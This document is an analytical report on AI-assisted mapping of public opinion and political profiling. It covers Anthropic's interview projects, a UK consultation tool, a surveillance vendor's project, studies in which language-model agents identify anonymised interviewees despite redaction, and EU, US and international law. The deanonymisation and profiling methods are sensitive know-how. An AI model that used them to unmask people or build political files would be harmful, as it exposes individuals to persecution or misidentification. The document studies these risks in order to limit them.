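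Turnout was 65.9% among people who saw the advertisements and 67.8% among otherwise similar people who did not. The gap was about 17 percentage points in the group that the advertisers had apparently targeted most. The study was observational, so the advertisers may have picked people who were already less likely to vote. The researchers adjusted for 35 characteristics, including past voting, but this may not have removed every difference between the groups. Turnout also did not differ significantly between people who saw the advertisements and people who saw no political advertisements.

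Kim and colleagues say the average gap amounts to about 4.7 million fewer votes nationally. That is 1.86% of roughly 250 million people, nearly the whole American voting-age population, so the figure holds only if almost every adult saw one of the ads. The targeting also relied mostly on race and place. Russian operators selected black voters through Facebook interests such as "Martin Luther King, Jr.", so they didn't need a record of what each person believed.

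An average can also hide a successful attempt to divide people. If a message moves half the population three points in one direction and the other half three points in the opposite direction, the average effect is zero, but the two halves are now six points further apart. A belief map could help a propagandist who wants that result find an issue that produces it.

Finally, a campaign can look for people who already have an audience, the factor that mattered most in how far the Rybar network's tweets spread. A large audience can make up for a weaker message. A post that persuaded 5% of 800 readers would move 40 people, while one that persuaded 1% of 600,000 would move 6,000. Follower counts are enough to find a large account, but a belief map might show whether its owner would agree to help, which is more valuable than knowing most readers' opinions. Experiments that recruit and pay participants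 individually cannot measure this advantage.

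## The dual-use debate over tools that read public opinion

Companies and governments also use language models to learn what large numbers of people think, often for good reasons, and their methods are much like a propagandist's. Belief mapping is therefore dual-use, meaning that the same method serves both good and harmful ends, and people disagree about how freely to share it. The evidence favours sharing the general method but protecting the records of what individuals said, because outsiders have already identified participants in some published AI interviews.

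### Interviews with 80,508 people

Anthropic's records of Claude conversations showed what people asked for, but not how they felt about AI or what they did with the answers. The company therefore built Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts interviews. Anthropic (2025) describes a first test with 1,250 people recruited through crowdworking sites: 1,000 from a wide range of jobs, 125 scientists and 125 creative professionals. Researchers edited the interview plan, and Claude then interviewed each person for 10 to 15 minutes. Anthropic published all the transcripts with the participants' consent.

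A much larger project followed in December 2025, when Anthropic spent a week inviting Claude users to say what they wanted and feared from AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude labeled each person's answers with one main hope and any number of concerns. The most common hope was to do better work (19%), and the most common concern was unreliable answers (27%). About 13% worried about surveillance and privacy.

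Anthropic told participants beforehand that it would use their answers for research and might publish them without identifying details. It removed identities before a small team analysed the answers, and staff checked quotations again by hand. This time it published percentages and a collection of quotations, many labelled with a job and a country, instead of full transcripts.

The results describe people who already use Claude, and they depend on how the interviewer asked. About 25% of the North American interviewees raised jobs or the economy as a concern. In a conventional YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans, commissioned by Anthropic (2026), 64% were worried about job losses. Survey respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, while interviewees had to bring up concerns themselves. Both figures are valid, but a campaign that treated them as the same measure would think opinion had shifted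 sharply.

### A consultation on water

In 2025 the Independent Water Commission asked the public how to improve the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. Its *Summary of Responses to the Call for Evidence* reports that it received over 50,000 responses in eight weeks. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a government AI tool called Consult sorted them into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. The same publication estimates that sorting consultation responses by hand takes officials 75,000 days a year and costs £20 million. That is about £267 a day, slightly more than the £240 for Consult's sorting.

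The government's main claim about accuracy makes Consult look better than it is, because Consult had two chances to match a group of experts, while the groups had one chance to match each other. Consult agreed with at least one of the two groups almost 83% of the time, and the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison because each covers a single pair. Consult still did slightly better on these, scoring 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, compared with 0.74 between the groups.

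The government says this analysis helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. Officials also read the responses from interested organisations in detail, and DSIT's *Consult*, the department's record of the tool, states that the tool makes no policy decisions. But consultation responses, like social media posts, may not represent the public, because a campaign group can persuade thousands of supporters to write in.

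### The same steps in a surveillance product

The project that Anthropic traced to the surveillance vendor S2T used a model in a very similar way:

| | Anthropic's 80,508 interviews | Water consultation | S2T project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Users who accepted an invitation | People who chose to respond | Social media posts |
| What people knew | Anthropic would use their answers for research | The commission would read their answers | Probably nothing |
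| The model's task | Label hopes, fears and feelings about AI | Label themes | Label each poster's group, location and politics |
| Result | Public percentages and quotations | Public summary | Private briefings with suggested counter-messages |
| Who holds the records | Anthropic | Government bodies | The vendor, and perhaps its customers |

Whether the operator keeps an entry for each person and can act against that person matters more than how the software extracts opinions. The good projects and the bad one both scored sentiment. Anthropic's software rated the feelings about AI expressed in each interview from one to seven, and S2T's produced sentiment scores for each Gulf nationality. Reporting totals doesn't separate the projects either, because S2T's briefings also contained totals.

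Consent and openness are clearer differences. Claude users could ignore the invitation, and anyone can read and criticise the published results. The people in S2T's system were given no choice and could not correct a wrong label, because they did not know it existed.

Protecting participants' identities depends partly on trust in Anthropic. The company may store the December interviews for up to five years. For interviews since 23 March 2026, it collects account data along with the answers and may compare one person's answers across studies. It may also share responses with selected researchers or journalists, depending on choices the person makes during the interview. Anthropic's privacy policy for the interviews also allows it to use the data to improve products and train models. These practices do not make the project a surveillance operation, but Anthropic has much of the information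 it would need to build individual profiles, and its own rules are an important reason it does not.

Many people may find that uncomfortable. In the YouGov survey, only 15% of the Americans polled trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution. The question was not about interview records, so this is only indirect evidence of how people would feel about them.

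### Putting names to anonymous interviews

Anthropic redacted some details from the 1,250 transcripts it published. Within a day, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University wrote to the company that some participants were still identifiable. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and had a model search the web for that work. The model found the right publications for six interviews. Some were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

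Being identified could hurt these people. Some had expressed doubts about their technical skills or criticised colleagues, and others described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow.

Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, which many would reasonably take as a promise of anonymity. People can agree to publication without realising that a stranger could find their name for very little money.

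Two further studies confirmed the problem. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* tried to identify the interviewees in 33 of the scientists' interviews. Its model named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. In *AgentDoxx* (October 2026), Wen and Li searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 probable matches, or 3.4%. They generally counted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four attempts, which removes random mistakes but not consistent ones. They had no list of true identities to check against. If Anthropic had also published the 80,508 later interviews and the same share were identifiable, about 2,800 people would have been exposed.

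To measure accurately how often models could name interviewees, Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial interviews using public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best setups each named 47% to 48% of these people, and two of the five used open-weight models. The figure would be lower for the general population, because everyone in the sample had put information about themselves online. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors in the sample but only 6% of the actors, probably because a professor's research is distinctive and easy to look up.

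Ordinary redaction offered little protection. Wen and Li tested it on 143 interviews whose speakers had already been identified by at least one model. After software masked the names of people, places and organisations, at least one model could still identify 85% of the speakers, because a job, a project and a span of years can be enough to pick out one person. Replacing true details with false ones reduced the average success rate from 75% to 34%, but it also made the interviews less useful for research. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced the rate to 22%, but someone running an open-weight model could leave that instruction out.

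Wrong identifications are dangerous too. When a model had the right name in its search results but didn't choose it, it named another specific person 82% of the time. If a security service used such a tool to unmask a critic, an unrelated person could be questioned or arrested instead.

### The case for withholding the tools

The argument for restraint has three premises: language models make profiling cheaper, hostile actors do not have the method, and researchers could keep it from them by not publishing.

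The claim about cost is true for reading and labelling. Consult processed responses for about half a penny each, and the February deanonymisation study spent $1 to $4 per online profile. Its researchers think their models mostly relied on clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, so the main change was the price. Getting people to speak honestly and finding an audience for propaganda are still expensive.

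Hostile actors mostly have the method already. Chinese, Iranian and commercial operators have used models to profile people, and anyone can download a capable model. But hostile actors may still lack more specific resources, such as hand-coded interviews in a minority's language or a classifier that can interpret that group's jokes and indirect complaints. A government persecuting that minority might gain more from these than from a better general model.

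Withholding a method does little when others can simply give a model a list of categories and a pile of posts. Withholding interviews that took years to collect can do more, because a hostile government might find it very hard to collect them again. Li made a similar distinction. She thought publishing her findings added little risk because suitable AI agents were already widely available, but she withheld her prompts, code and the names she had found. Wen and Li kept even their artificial interviews private because the interviews were based on real people. They are designing a service that would let other researchers run tests under controlled access.

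### The case for openness

Supporters of openness argue that defenders and the public need these tools, and that states already have them.

Tools that read public opinion meet a real need. A ministry that receives 50,000 letters needs a way to read them, and social scientists can now study questions that were once too expensive. In *The Third Ambition*, Neuman and Coleman (2026) compare language models to genomic databases and sky surveys, because the models contain patterns from an enormous amount of human writing. They also warn that this writing overrepresents Western, English-language and online sources. Their proposal supports open research on models, but much of that research involves questioning the model itself, which does not require publishing interviews with living people.

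Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes. Anthropic's release of the transcripts allowed Li to show that the company's redaction was weak, but it also put the participants at risk. An independent team could have tested the redaction before publication, under an agreement to keep any names secret.

Further releases can still do harm even though some states already have the tools. A party office, a private investigator or a stalker may benefit more from a finished product than a Chinese intelligence unit would, because they may have much less expertise. States may also have the software but lack the data. The same information also gives some people more power than others. Police who learn which households distrust them can arrest the people who live there, while a resident can do little with the same list.

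When officials and companies map opinion, the public would benefit from knowing who paid, what the model was asked to label, how often it was wrong and who can see the results. Publishing this would let people challenge a bad map without exposing the individual records behind it.

### Platforms sold as defence

Vendors can present an influence platform as protection against foreign propaganda, which makes it harder to choose between restraint and openness. S2T's system recommended messages to counter hostile views, and a Gulf government might sincerely regard that as self-defence. If defenders should have these tools, such a vendor seems to have a good claim to them.

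The product's other features weaken that claim. To answer a false rumour, a government needs to know what the rumour says, where it is spreading and which groups believe it, and it can then reply under its own name. It does not need fake accounts, which both S2T's operator and the Malaysian platform had, or a record of each poster's political leaning. A buyer or regulator can look for these features without guessing at the vendor's intentions.

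Detecting coordinated fake accounts is harder because investigators have to examine accounts one by one. They can start with behaviour, such as dozens of accounts posting identical text within seconds of each other, before looking at political opinions. They will still make mistakes, partly because real activists also copy and paste slogans. A defensive programme therefore needs a way for people to contest a label. It also needs a deadline for deleting the records of accounts that turn out to be genuine, because a vendor that keeps them indefinitely is building something closer to a database for political surveillance.

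### Releasing totals instead of transcripts

Researchers can avoid many of these risks by publishing totals. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each study about 250,000 Claude conversations without seeing any of them. The teams wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and software grouped the answers (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). The system dropped groups with too few people, and staff reviewed the rest. Anthropic shared most results about misuse of Claude but removed descriptions of how users had evaded its safeguards.

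Before releasing the data publicly, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone in it. They failed, although they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). This is much better evidence of safety than a promise that the data is anonymous, but the test covered only one team with limited time, and the data will remain public as models improve.

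Totals can also reveal more than their publisher intended. The appendix gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. If the only other category is "high" and the publisher has hidden it, readers can still work out that it contains exactly one conversation. That alone doesn't identify the person, but it could if another table broke the same conversations down by town and occupation.

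The main drawback is that outsiders cannot check the labels. The three teams first tried their questions on a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's. Anthropic also found that Claude, when asked to name a problem in every conversation, names one even when nothing is wrong. Similarly, if an analyst asks what each villager resents about the police, a belief map may show resentment everywhere. Including "nothing" as an answer helps, and whoever holds the transcripts can have experts label a random sample in private and publish the error rates.

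The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, which Anthropic sees as an obstacle to expanding it. A small university team might struggle to run similar checks.

### Harm to groups

Removing names does not stop a map of a group's beliefs from being used against the group. Suppose researchers interview 200 of the 2,500 people in the hill villages of the hypothetical district, with their full consent, and report that about half of the residents distrust the police. No reader can identify an interviewee, but if the army responds by cutting off the villages, the harm falls mostly on the 2,300 people who never consented to the study. The anthropologists who opposed the Human Terrain System raised a similar concern about whole populations.

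Anthropic's privacy rules for the pilot cover part of this problem. They count it as a harm if the data reveals something sensitive about a small, recognisable group, such as a local religious congregation, but not if it reveals patterns in a large population. They leave other concerns about groups to the people who design and approve each study. An ethics board is well placed to consider these concerns only if it asks who could use the findings against the group, as well as whether anyone could identify a participant.

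In the hypothetical district, a board might let researchers publish beliefs about vaccines for each village but attitudes to the police only for the district as a whole. Withholding the village figures on police can also harm residents. If an abusive police unit is causing the distrust, those figures might be the evidence that gets it removed. The board should therefore ask residents, including some who were not interviewed, whether they want the village figures published, and should expect them to disagree with each other.

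### Conditions on funders

Researchers can negotiate terms that protect their independence before they accept money or data. Anthropic's agreements with its three partners limited its review of their work to user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential information and accuracy. The partners could publish results that embarrassed the company, although Anthropic chose teams it already knew and paid for the analysis.

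A team working for an army or a ministry would also need terms that protect the people it studies. It could insist on telling interviewees who is paying and what the funder does, and on publishing its methods and error rates. It could require the funder to agree not to use the work to select individuals. A statement of intent, like the one the Habitus researchers made, does not bind DARPA or anyone else who obtains the tools.

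Even a funder's signed promise is hard to enforce once it has the files, because the researchers may never learn how it uses them. They have much more control if they keep the transcripts themselves, give the funder only totals from which an outside team has tried to recover individual answers, and delete the link between names and answers as soon as the study no longer needs it.

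## Laws and proposed controls on political profiling

Unlike a funder's promise, a statute can bind companies and agencies that never agreed to it. Suppose a firm copies the public posts of 200,000 voters, uses a language model to label each person's politics and religion, and sells the named records to a government. European Union law forbids most of this if the voters live in the EU, although a firm based elsewhere may ignore it. American law places few restrictions on the firm and mainly limits what federal agencies may keep about Americans. International law places few limits on any of this until someone uses the records to coerce or attack people.

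### Data protection in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveals a person's political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Processing includes copying, labelling and selling the data.

The prohibition also covers inferences. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* describes a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the prohibition extends to data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information". In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court added that it applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a firm can't defend itself by pointing out that its labels are often wrong.

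From 2017 the Austrian postal company ran a similar business, using an algorithm to estimate people's affinity for political parties from social and demographic data and selling address lists for targeted advertising. One man was offended to learn which party it had assigned him and sued for €1,000, although the company had not passed on his record. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle someone to compensation, so he had to show that he had suffered damage. Few people will sue on those terms, and most people in a belief map never learn that they are in it, so enforcement depends on regulators.

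The firm's best defence is an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public". It might cover a woman's post saying that she votes for the Greens, but probably not political views that the model has guessed from a man's posts about football and music, because he has not published the views themselves. The court read the exception narrowly in 2024, when it held that a man's public remark about his sexual orientation did not allow Meta to use other data about it for advertising. Even for the woman's post, the firm would need a separate legal basis for selling her record, and would normally have to tell her that it held it.

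The GDPR applies to firms outside the EU that monitor people inside it, but fines against these firms are difficult to collect. In 2024, the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million. Clearview, an American company that copied billions of photographs from the internet for facial recognition, had no European office and replied that the GDPR did not apply to it.

The law may not reach the buyer either. EU data protection law does not cover a member state's own national security work, and a foreign intelligence service will not answer to a European regulator. A separate directive allows European police to process data about political opinions only where strictly necessary. The GDPR also does not cover village or constituency totals that nobody can trace to individuals.

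Legal protections can have wider gaps outside Europe. Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act of 2010 treats political opinions as sensitive data, but it exempts the federal and state governments. It also exempts data that a company processes abroad, unless the company intends further processing in Malaysia. A foreign contractor that profiled Malaysian voters for a Malaysian government body could try to use both exemptions.

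The GDPR may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that data should not always count as personal just because somebody could identify the person. A firm that replaced names with code numbers might then have argued that it was free to sell its records, although models can now identify many people from what they write. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, national governments rejected that change and kept the existing definition. They agreed their position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament did not yet have a position four days later, when Rijo (2026) reported on the deal in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*.

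Another proposed amendment would let AI developers process some sensitive data. According to a note from the Council of the EU, the Commission's version applies only where the developer does not aim to process such data but some of it remains anyway. That could help a company training a general chatbot on web pages, but not a firm that sells political labels. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the governments' early changes but still wanted the EU to reject the whole package.

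### Political advertising rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), on political advertising, restricts how a campaign may use a belief map to target online advertisements. A campaign may use personal data to target online political advertisements only if it collected the data from the person concerned, that person gave explicit consent specifically for political advertising, and the targeting does not involve profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions. The European Commission says the regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025.

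The firm's file fails all three. The firm got the data by copying posts, and nobody consented. Under the regulation, a campaign also cannot avoid the need for consent by showing that people had made their data public. Asking for consent afterwards would not help, because consent does not lift the ban on profiling from political opinions. Parties may still write to their own members and subscribers, as long as they don't use personal data to choose who gets which message.

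These conditions apply to online advertisements, so a party that used the same file to decide which doors to knock on would fall under the GDPR instead. The advertising regulation's definitions also require a message. Preparing an advertisement counts as political advertising, and the regulation's introduction mentions data analytics firms, so a consultant who built a map for a particular campaign might be covered. A firm that sold the map to a security service that never advertised almost certainly would not be.

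In the three months before an election or referendum, the EU regulation allows companies to sell related political advertising only to sponsors who declare that they are EU citizens, foreign residents with a vote, or EU organisations without foreign owners. This stops foreign governments from buying such advertisements in the ordinary way, but it does little about fake accounts that present propaganda as personal opinion. The regulation rightly exempts genuine personal opinions, so someone has to prove that the accounts are fake before it can apply to them.

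The transparency rules are more useful to outsiders. Campaigns that use personal data to target people online must disclose which groups they targeted, what data they used and whether they used AI. Approved researchers, journalists, election observers, civil society groups and political parties can request this information for free. Companies must also keep records of their political advertising services for seven years.

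Data protection authorities are responsible for enforcement, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings them together, was still preparing guidelines on targeting in March 2026 (EDPB (2026)). An earlier case suggests that enforcement can be slow. In 2023, the privacy group noyb complained that the European Commission had targeted advertisements at people according to their political views. The EU's data protection supervisor eventually reprimanded the Commission, as Brussels Signal's *EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data* (2024) reports. It ordered nothing further because the Commission had already stopped processing the data. A reprimand more than a year later may discourage the next campaign, but a party that has just won an election might find that penalty acceptable.

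Google and Meta responded to the law by ending political advertising in the EU, so small parties and charities lost a cheap way to reach people, and researchers lost a source of evidence about campaigns.

### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans certain practices. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The ban that seems closest to political profiling covers systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer, among other things, their political opinions or religious beliefs. The act defines biometric data as data, such as a facial image, produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

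The words of a post do not easily fit this definition. A firm that inferred a woman's politics from her face or the sound of her voice in a video would probably break the law, but one that used a transcript of the same video probably would not. The Commission's guidelines on a related ban, which covers inferring emotions at work and in schools, support this reading. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, they exclude systems that infer emotion or sentiment without biometric data from that ban. The guidelines are not binding, and a court could decide that a person's writing style is a behavioural characteristic, but reading someone's stated opinion would still be different from measuring their style.

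Profiling by itself does not violate the ban on manipulation. The ban covers only manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This would be hard to prove for most of the operations that AI companies have found, because nobody knows whether those operations changed any decisions. A related ban on exploiting people's economic situation might cover approaching a recruit because he is short of money, but it also requires significant harm.

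Two less obvious bans may matter more because they concern how people use the file. The first covers social scoring, which means classifying people over time by their behaviour or their known or inferred characteristics, then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. A housing office could break this rule if it bought the firm's labels and moved government critics down its waiting list. The second forbids using a profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, so police could not use a system that flagged people as future rioters only because of their inferred politics.

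The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The text marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds bans on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material, but does not extend the biometric ban to text. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), published that month, lists 2 December 2026 as the date the new bans begin to apply.

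The amendments also postponed the act's duties for "high-risk" systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. These include systems meant to influence how people vote, but not tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organising a campaign. The maker of a belief map could claim that this exclusion covers its product, since only the campaign's staff look at it.

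The AI Act does not apply to systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company does the work. A firm that built a map solely for an army would therefore be exempt from every ban above, including the one on social scoring. Because the exemption is limited to these purposes, the act would still apply if the firm sold the same product to the police or a political party. The firm would also still have to deal with the GDPR, since the exemption is from the AI Act only.

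### Selling and keeping records in the United States

The United States has no federal law equivalent to the GDPR. A company can generally infer Americans' politics from their public posts and sell the results to an American campaign. The Privacy Act of 1974 is the main limit on federal agencies that buy such results. It forbids them to keep records of how a person exercises First Amendment rights such as speech, religion and assembly, which clearly covers records of a person's political posts. The act allows such records if a statute or the person authorises them, or if they are "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity".

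The law enforcement exception is broad, and courts disagree about how long it lasts. In 2004 the FBI wrote a memo about the people who ran Antiwar.com, a news and opinion website, and one of them, Eric Garris, sued to have the memo deleted. A federal appeals court in California ordered the FBI to delete it in 2019 because the bureau had not shown that keeping it served any current law enforcement activity. But the appeals court in Washington ruled in 1996 that an agency may keep such a record if it was relevant when the agency collected it, which means the agency can keep a political file permanently even if its investigation finds nothing.

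The Privacy Act protects only American citizens and permanent residents, so it does not cover a foreign student in Ohio or anyone in the Afghan villages that Human Terrain Teams visited. It also does not bind state or local police. A contractor that runs a filing system for a federal agency must follow the Act, but an agency that searches a company's own database may claim that the records belong to the company.

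If the buyer is a hostile foreign government, two newer measures may apply. Congress passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act in 2024, and the Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data took effect in April 2025.

| | 2024 act | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced by | Federal Trade Commission | Justice Department |
| Countries | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | The same four, plus Cuba and Venezuela |
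| Minimum number of people | None | From over 100 to over 100,000, depending on the data |
| Religion | Covered | Not covered |
| Political opinions | Not covered | Not covered |
| Public information | Exempts firms that make generally available information available | Excludes lawfully public data from widely distributed media |

Neither the act nor the rule lists political opinions, so both could miss the data in the file that a propagandist most wants. They might still cover the sale because of other data in the file. The act covers the religion labels and records of a person's activity across websites over time. The rule covers some combinations of identifiers, such as a name with an advertising ID, once the seller has them for more than 100,000 Americans.

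The firm would probably answer that it had used only public posts. That argument is good for the posts but weaker for the labels, because nobody had published which of 200,000 people were Baptists who distrusted the president. The firm could also sell to the government of a Gulf country that is on neither list. The Justice Department's rule would then mainly require the contract to forbid resale of any covered data to the listed countries.

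American law on the propaganda itself is just as patchy. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* describes prosecutors using emergency economic powers, money laundering statutes and the law on foreign agents against one operation at a time. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write binding rules on AI-generated campaign content, and its existing ban on misrepresentation covers candidates and their agents but not foreign governments. California and some other states require certain automated accounts to identify themselves. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and The Regulatory Review expects it to challenge the rules on automated accounts.

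### Military messages aimed at Americans

Two federal statutes protect the American public from its own government's influence operations. One forbids the Defense Department to spend money on "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" unless another law specifically authorises it. The other forbids covert action intended to influence American political processes, public opinion, policies or media. (The better-known Smith-Mundt Act concerns the State Department and the government's foreign broadcasters, so it does not bind the military.)

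These rules depend on the intended audience and the place, so a message written for readers in Manila can reach Chicago within seconds without breaking them. They also don't protect the readers in Manila. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake accounts during the pandemic to disparage China's Covid-19 vaccine to Filipinos. Neither statute prevented that, and neither would prevent an analyst from mapping Filipinos' fears about vaccines beforehand.

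### International law and civilians in war

States have never agreed on a general ban on propaganda. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires its parties to prohibit propaganda for war and the advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Most influence operations involve neither. International law also forbids states to intervene in each other's internal affairs, but the International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that unlawful intervention involves coercion. Lawyers disagree about whether large-scale covert lying during an election can amount to coercion, but merely compiling an accurate map of voters' beliefs almost certainly does not.

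In war, the Hague Regulations of 1907 permit "measures necessary for obtaining information about the enemy and the country", and Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, lists misinformation among permitted ruses. An army may therefore study a population and deceive its enemy. But it may not use violence or threats of violence mainly to spread terror among civilians, and this ban still applies when the threats draw on a map of what those civilians fear.

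The Fourth Geneva Convention (1949) is stricter about people under occupation. It forbids physical or moral coercion of civilians, particularly to obtain information, so an occupying army could not lawfully threaten a villager's family to make him answer an interviewer. It also bans "pressure or propaganda" to get people to enlist voluntarily in the occupier's forces. This ban is an unusually direct limit on message targeting, but it does not cover messages urging people to trust the occupier or inform on their neighbours.

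The strongest rules concern attacks. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and under guidance the International Committee of the Red Cross published in 2009, political support does not count as direct participation. In the hypothetical district, none of the 200 people who favour the armed group would be a lawful target merely for favouring it. Additional Protocol I also requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. There would be considerable doubt about anyone identified only by a list on which 84% of the names are wrong.

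The law limits detention less strictly, since an occupier may intern civilians for "imperative reasons of security" and initially decides for itself what those reasons are. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy, but the United States denies that the covenant binds it outside its own territory. No treaty deals specifically with recording what civilians believe.

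### Limiting the trade in data

The simplest reform would be to add political opinions and inferred beliefs to the American lists of protected data. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department could enforce it under their existing powers. Lawmakers would also need to specify that a label inferred from public posts is not itself public information, or firms could still rely on the exemption for public information.

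A determined buyer could get around the reform by copying the posts itself, or by buying software instead of a finished file. The reform would therefore work best against buyers with little technical skill, and for records that nobody can copy from the internet, such as voter files and shopping histories. California already lets residents use a single request to ask every registered data broker to delete their records, but its law also exempts public information.

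Limits on sales to Americans would face a constitutional challenge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in marketing, because the law restricted speech based on its content and who was speaking. A ban on sales to hostile governments is easier to defend on security grounds.

A badly written rule could seriously harm research. A ban on all inferred political labels would have stopped the studies of Reddit users that measured how well models guess allegiance, and the public would have lost its best evidence about the risk. The GDPR addresses this with an exception for research under safeguards, but scholars have found its limits unclear. European regulators adopted draft guidelines on scientific research in 2026 and consulted on them until 25 June, according to Digital Watch's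 *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. A clear exception should cover labelling posts for a study but not selling a named list, even if the seller is a university.

### Models and vendors

A government could instead make AI developers responsible for political profiling. The AI Act already places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Qwen3, which came close to the experts at naming values in the Chinese interviews, is far below that. It uses about 3.3 billion parameters at a time and learned from about 36 trillion pieces of text. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took:

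6 × 3.3 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

That is about 7% of the threshold. Lowering the threshold would not recall copies already downloaded. Developers can enforce their own usage policies on accounts they host, but a legal duty to refuse political labelling would also block scholars who make the same requests as surveillance vendors. This is probably the least promising place for a new law.

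Sanctions on vendors are easier to target. The US Treasury can freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it, the Commerce Department can restrict exports to it, and the EU has similar powers. The record so far is discouraging, since a firm paid by its own government can manage without American customers. The EU sanctioned Russia's Social Design Agency in July 2023 for its part in a campaign that used imitation news sites, and the United States followed in March 2024. In September 2024, the Justice Department was still seizing 32 web domains linked to the campaign.

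Chinese agencies could also switch to other vendors. Ohlberg notes that GoLaxy's own files list partner companies, including one for creating fake social media personas. Sanctions on a parent institution would reach more of these firms, but the Chinese Academy of Sciences also employs many scientists who have nothing to do with propaganda. Ohlberg recommends that Western universities consider the academy's work on persuasion when they vet Chinese partners. Checking individual laboratories and their spin-off companies would protect more legitimate research than banning the whole academy.

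For vendors in Europe, export licences could work better than sanctions because governments there can act directly against the firms and their bank accounts. EU law already lets governments require a licence to export surveillance technology that is not on the EU's control list if a foreign buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. This rule covers products specially designed for covert surveillance, but a vendor may argue that reading public posts is not covert. The EU could settle this by explicitly covering software that builds political profiles of individuals. It could exempt general tools for labelling text so that researchers would not need licences for them.

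### Buyers, auditors and platforms

Governments are the customers in many of the worst cases. Rules on government purchasing have an advantage over rules on software because they apply whichever model the vendor uses. Agencies could be required to publish each contract for analysing public opinion, with the vendor's name, the categories it labels, its error rates, whether it keeps records of individuals and when it deletes them. Legislatures could withhold funding from agencies that refuse, and public auditors could check the contracts.

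Ohlberg used Chinese procurement records to describe the industry, but found that military and intelligence units typically do not disclose details of what they buy. Such units would withhold the same details in most countries. An agency could also call the work "media monitoring" or hide it inside a larger contract. For secret purchases, the best substitute for public disclosure is a full report to a legislative committee whose members can see the files.

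Disclosure would make the hypothetical sale harder to hide but would not stop it. A stronger rule would forbid agencies to buy records that they could not lawfully collect themselves. The US House of Representatives passed a similar bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, in April 2024, but the Senate did not pass it. The bill dealt mainly with data that police would otherwise need a court order to get, which leaves out most public posts. Either rule would do little to hinder legitimate research, although a team working in a dangerous place might need to delay publishing the names of its local partners.

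Independent audits could make disclosure more trustworthy. The buyer's contract should give the auditor access to the working system, because a vendor could otherwise show a harmless demo. The auditor could look for named records and fake-account tools, test whether deletion works, and check a random sample of labels. Even a small sample can expose an inaccurate list. If only 16% of the names belong on it, a random check of 100 would find about 16 that do, give or take seven. But the auditor would usually have to judge each name from the person's posts, because asking strangers whether they support an armed group is unsafe and unlikely to produce honest answers. A full audit could also cost more than a small academic project, so the requirement should depend on whether the system keeps named records and who can act on them.

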